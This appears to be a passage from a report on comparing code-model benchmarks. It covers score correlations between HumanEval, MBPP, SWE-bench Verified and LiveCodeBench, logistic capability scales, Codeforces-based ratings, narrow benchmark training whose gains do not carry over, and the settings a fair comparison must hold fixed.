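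Zheng and colleagues give HumanEval and MBPP scores for 15 models. The correlation between the two is 0.90, so either benchmark is a good guide to which models are strong and which are weak. The correlation falls to 0.73 among the eight models that scored above 50% on HumanEval, as is typical when the range of scores is narrower. When a sample includes both GPT-3 and GPT-4, large differences in ability account for most of the variation in scores, but among similar models, chance and differences between the benchmarks matter more.

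A high correlation doesn't make it possible to convert a score on one benchmark into a score on the other:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 10.7% | 44.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 12.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 66.4% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 84.6% | 86.3% |

The two Llama models are 2 points apart on HumanEval and 13 points apart on MBPP. The two versions of GPT-4 are 18 points apart on HumanEval and less than one point apart on MBPP. A formula that fits the average trend would be badly wrong for at least one of these pairs.

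Correlations can also be much weaker between different kinds of task. Shibaev and colleagues give SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench scores for ten open models, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.42. Seven of the models were made by giving the other three additional training for software repairs. A more varied group, with both very weak and very strong models, would probably show a higher correlation.

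### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Because scores tend to rise together, statistical models can combine many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), and Epoch AI's own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, takes the same approach. The method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It then looks for the values that best fit the published scores, using the formula

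score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. For example, if model A was tested only on an old benchmark and model B only on a new one, the scores of models tested on both show how much harder the new one is.

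The formula also explains why equal gaps in percentage points don't mean equal gaps in capability. Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 0, another has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 2 should score 88% on the first and 27% on the second. If its capability rises to 3, it should score 95% and 50%. The same improvement adds 7 points on one benchmark and 23 on the other.

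Such a scale can place models in broad groups and track progress after an old benchmark becomes too easy. It can also predict a missing score, assuming the model follows the average pattern. A single capability value can't represent a model that is unusually good at one kind of task, has memorized one benchmark or had trouble with one harness. These differences become errors in the fit and matter most when two models have similar capability values.

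Contest ratings provide another common scale by comparing models with human competitors. Li and colleagues entered AlphaCode in ten simulated Codeforces contests. It ranked in the top 54.3% on average, and its estimated rating was 1238, higher than that of 72% of recently active users. Li and colleagues suggest that the percentages differ because stronger users enter contests more often, so the average contestant is stronger than the average active user.

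In 2023, OpenAI estimated GPT-4's Codeforces rating at 392, below 95% of users. GPT-4 and AlphaCode could each make up to ten attempts per problem, but AlphaCode chose its ten from a very large number of programs. The two systems also took part in different contests. GPT-4 solved no problems in about half of its simulated contests, and each of these counted as a zero in its average rating. Even with a shared rating scale, the systems therefore still need to be run under the same conditions to be compared.

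### Gains that don't carry over

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate across models because all-round progress raises both, but training a model for one benchmark may raise only that score. The table below shows this difference in the scores of the repair-trained models that Shibaev and colleagues tested. Indented models were trained from the one above them, and the three middle columns are the Django tasks described earlier.

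| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 47.4% | 28.2% |
| – OpenHands LM 32B | 37.2% | 66.6% | 48.8% | 13.9% | 25.8% |
| – Skywork-SWE | 38.0% | 68.8% | 57.7% | 41.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 67.4% | 43.5% | 46.8% | 61.0% |
| – DeepSWE-preview | 42.2% | 67.7% | 44.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |

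All seven repair-trained models gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified. On the other four tests, their scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons and rose in the other 10. Among the base models, Qwen3-32B was far ahead of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench but 17 points behind at completing methods.

The results are stronger evidence that the gains didn't carry over than that the training did general harm. One small model, SWE-agent-LM-7B, often failed to follow the instructions and accounts for four of the 18 drops in score. Among the other models, 14 scores fell and 10 rose, many by only a few points in a single run. Six of the seven models improved slightly at writing methods, while six got worse at completing them, so the effect of the training may depend on the task.

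Shibaev and colleagues trained two Qwen models on one Django task at a time. Scores on the trained task rose in all six cases, by 5 to 23 points. Scores on the other Django tasks and LiveCodeBench rose in five comparisons and fell in 13.

The size of the gains on SWE-bench is uncertain because Shibaev and colleagues took those scores from the developers' reports and ran only the other tests themselves. They list DeepSWE-preview at 42.2% and the model it was based on at 23.0%, but DeepSWE-preview scored 20.4%, lower than both, in the simple harness used by Bjarnason and colleagues.

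Shibaev and colleagues still consider benchmarks useful for separating weak, middling and leading models. They object to broad claims based on one or two scores, such as a blog post's claim that Chinese models were winning because Qwen3 Coder scored 67% on SWE-bench and GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%. Their criticism applies less to the developers of leading models, who usually report results on many benchmarks, than to researchers who train a smaller model for one task and test it only on that task.

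### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To compare two models, an evaluator has to keep the benchmark and the way of running it the same. To compare two benchmarks, the evaluator has to run the same model on both. In either case, these conditions need to match:

- **The model:** the exact version, including whether it is a base or chat model, and its reasoning setting.
- **The problems:** the same release and selection of problems, with the same weight for each difficulty level. When comparing two benchmarks, the problems will differ, but both sets should be newer than the model's training data.
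- **The prompt:** the same instructions, examples and information about the task.
- **The harness:** the same tools, stopping rules and method of finding the code in a reply.
- **The attempts:** the same temperature, number of programs, number of submissions and way of choosing them.
- **The limits:** the same time, memory, tokens and money, both for the model and for the programs it writes.
- **The verdict:** the same tests, or tests of similar strictness, and the same rule for partial credit.

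Even then, a difference has to be larger than its margin of error.

Identical settings aren't always fair. A prompt written for chat models may put a base model at a disadvantage, as probably happened to code-davinci-002. Using the best prompt for each model avoids this, but it favors developers who try more prompts. An evaluator can limit both problems by trying the same number of prompts for each model on separate practice problems, then using that model's best prompt for the real test.

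Problems newer than one model's training data may be older than another's. The evaluator therefore has to use only problems newer than the training data of every model compared, which leaves fewer problems and a larger margin of error.

Zan and colleagues called a completely fair comparison of code models almost impractical, partly because developers keep some models private. The fairest comparisons use scores that one evaluator measured for every model under published settings. If the scores in a table come from several sources, a small lead may reflect a difference in how the evaluators ran the tests.
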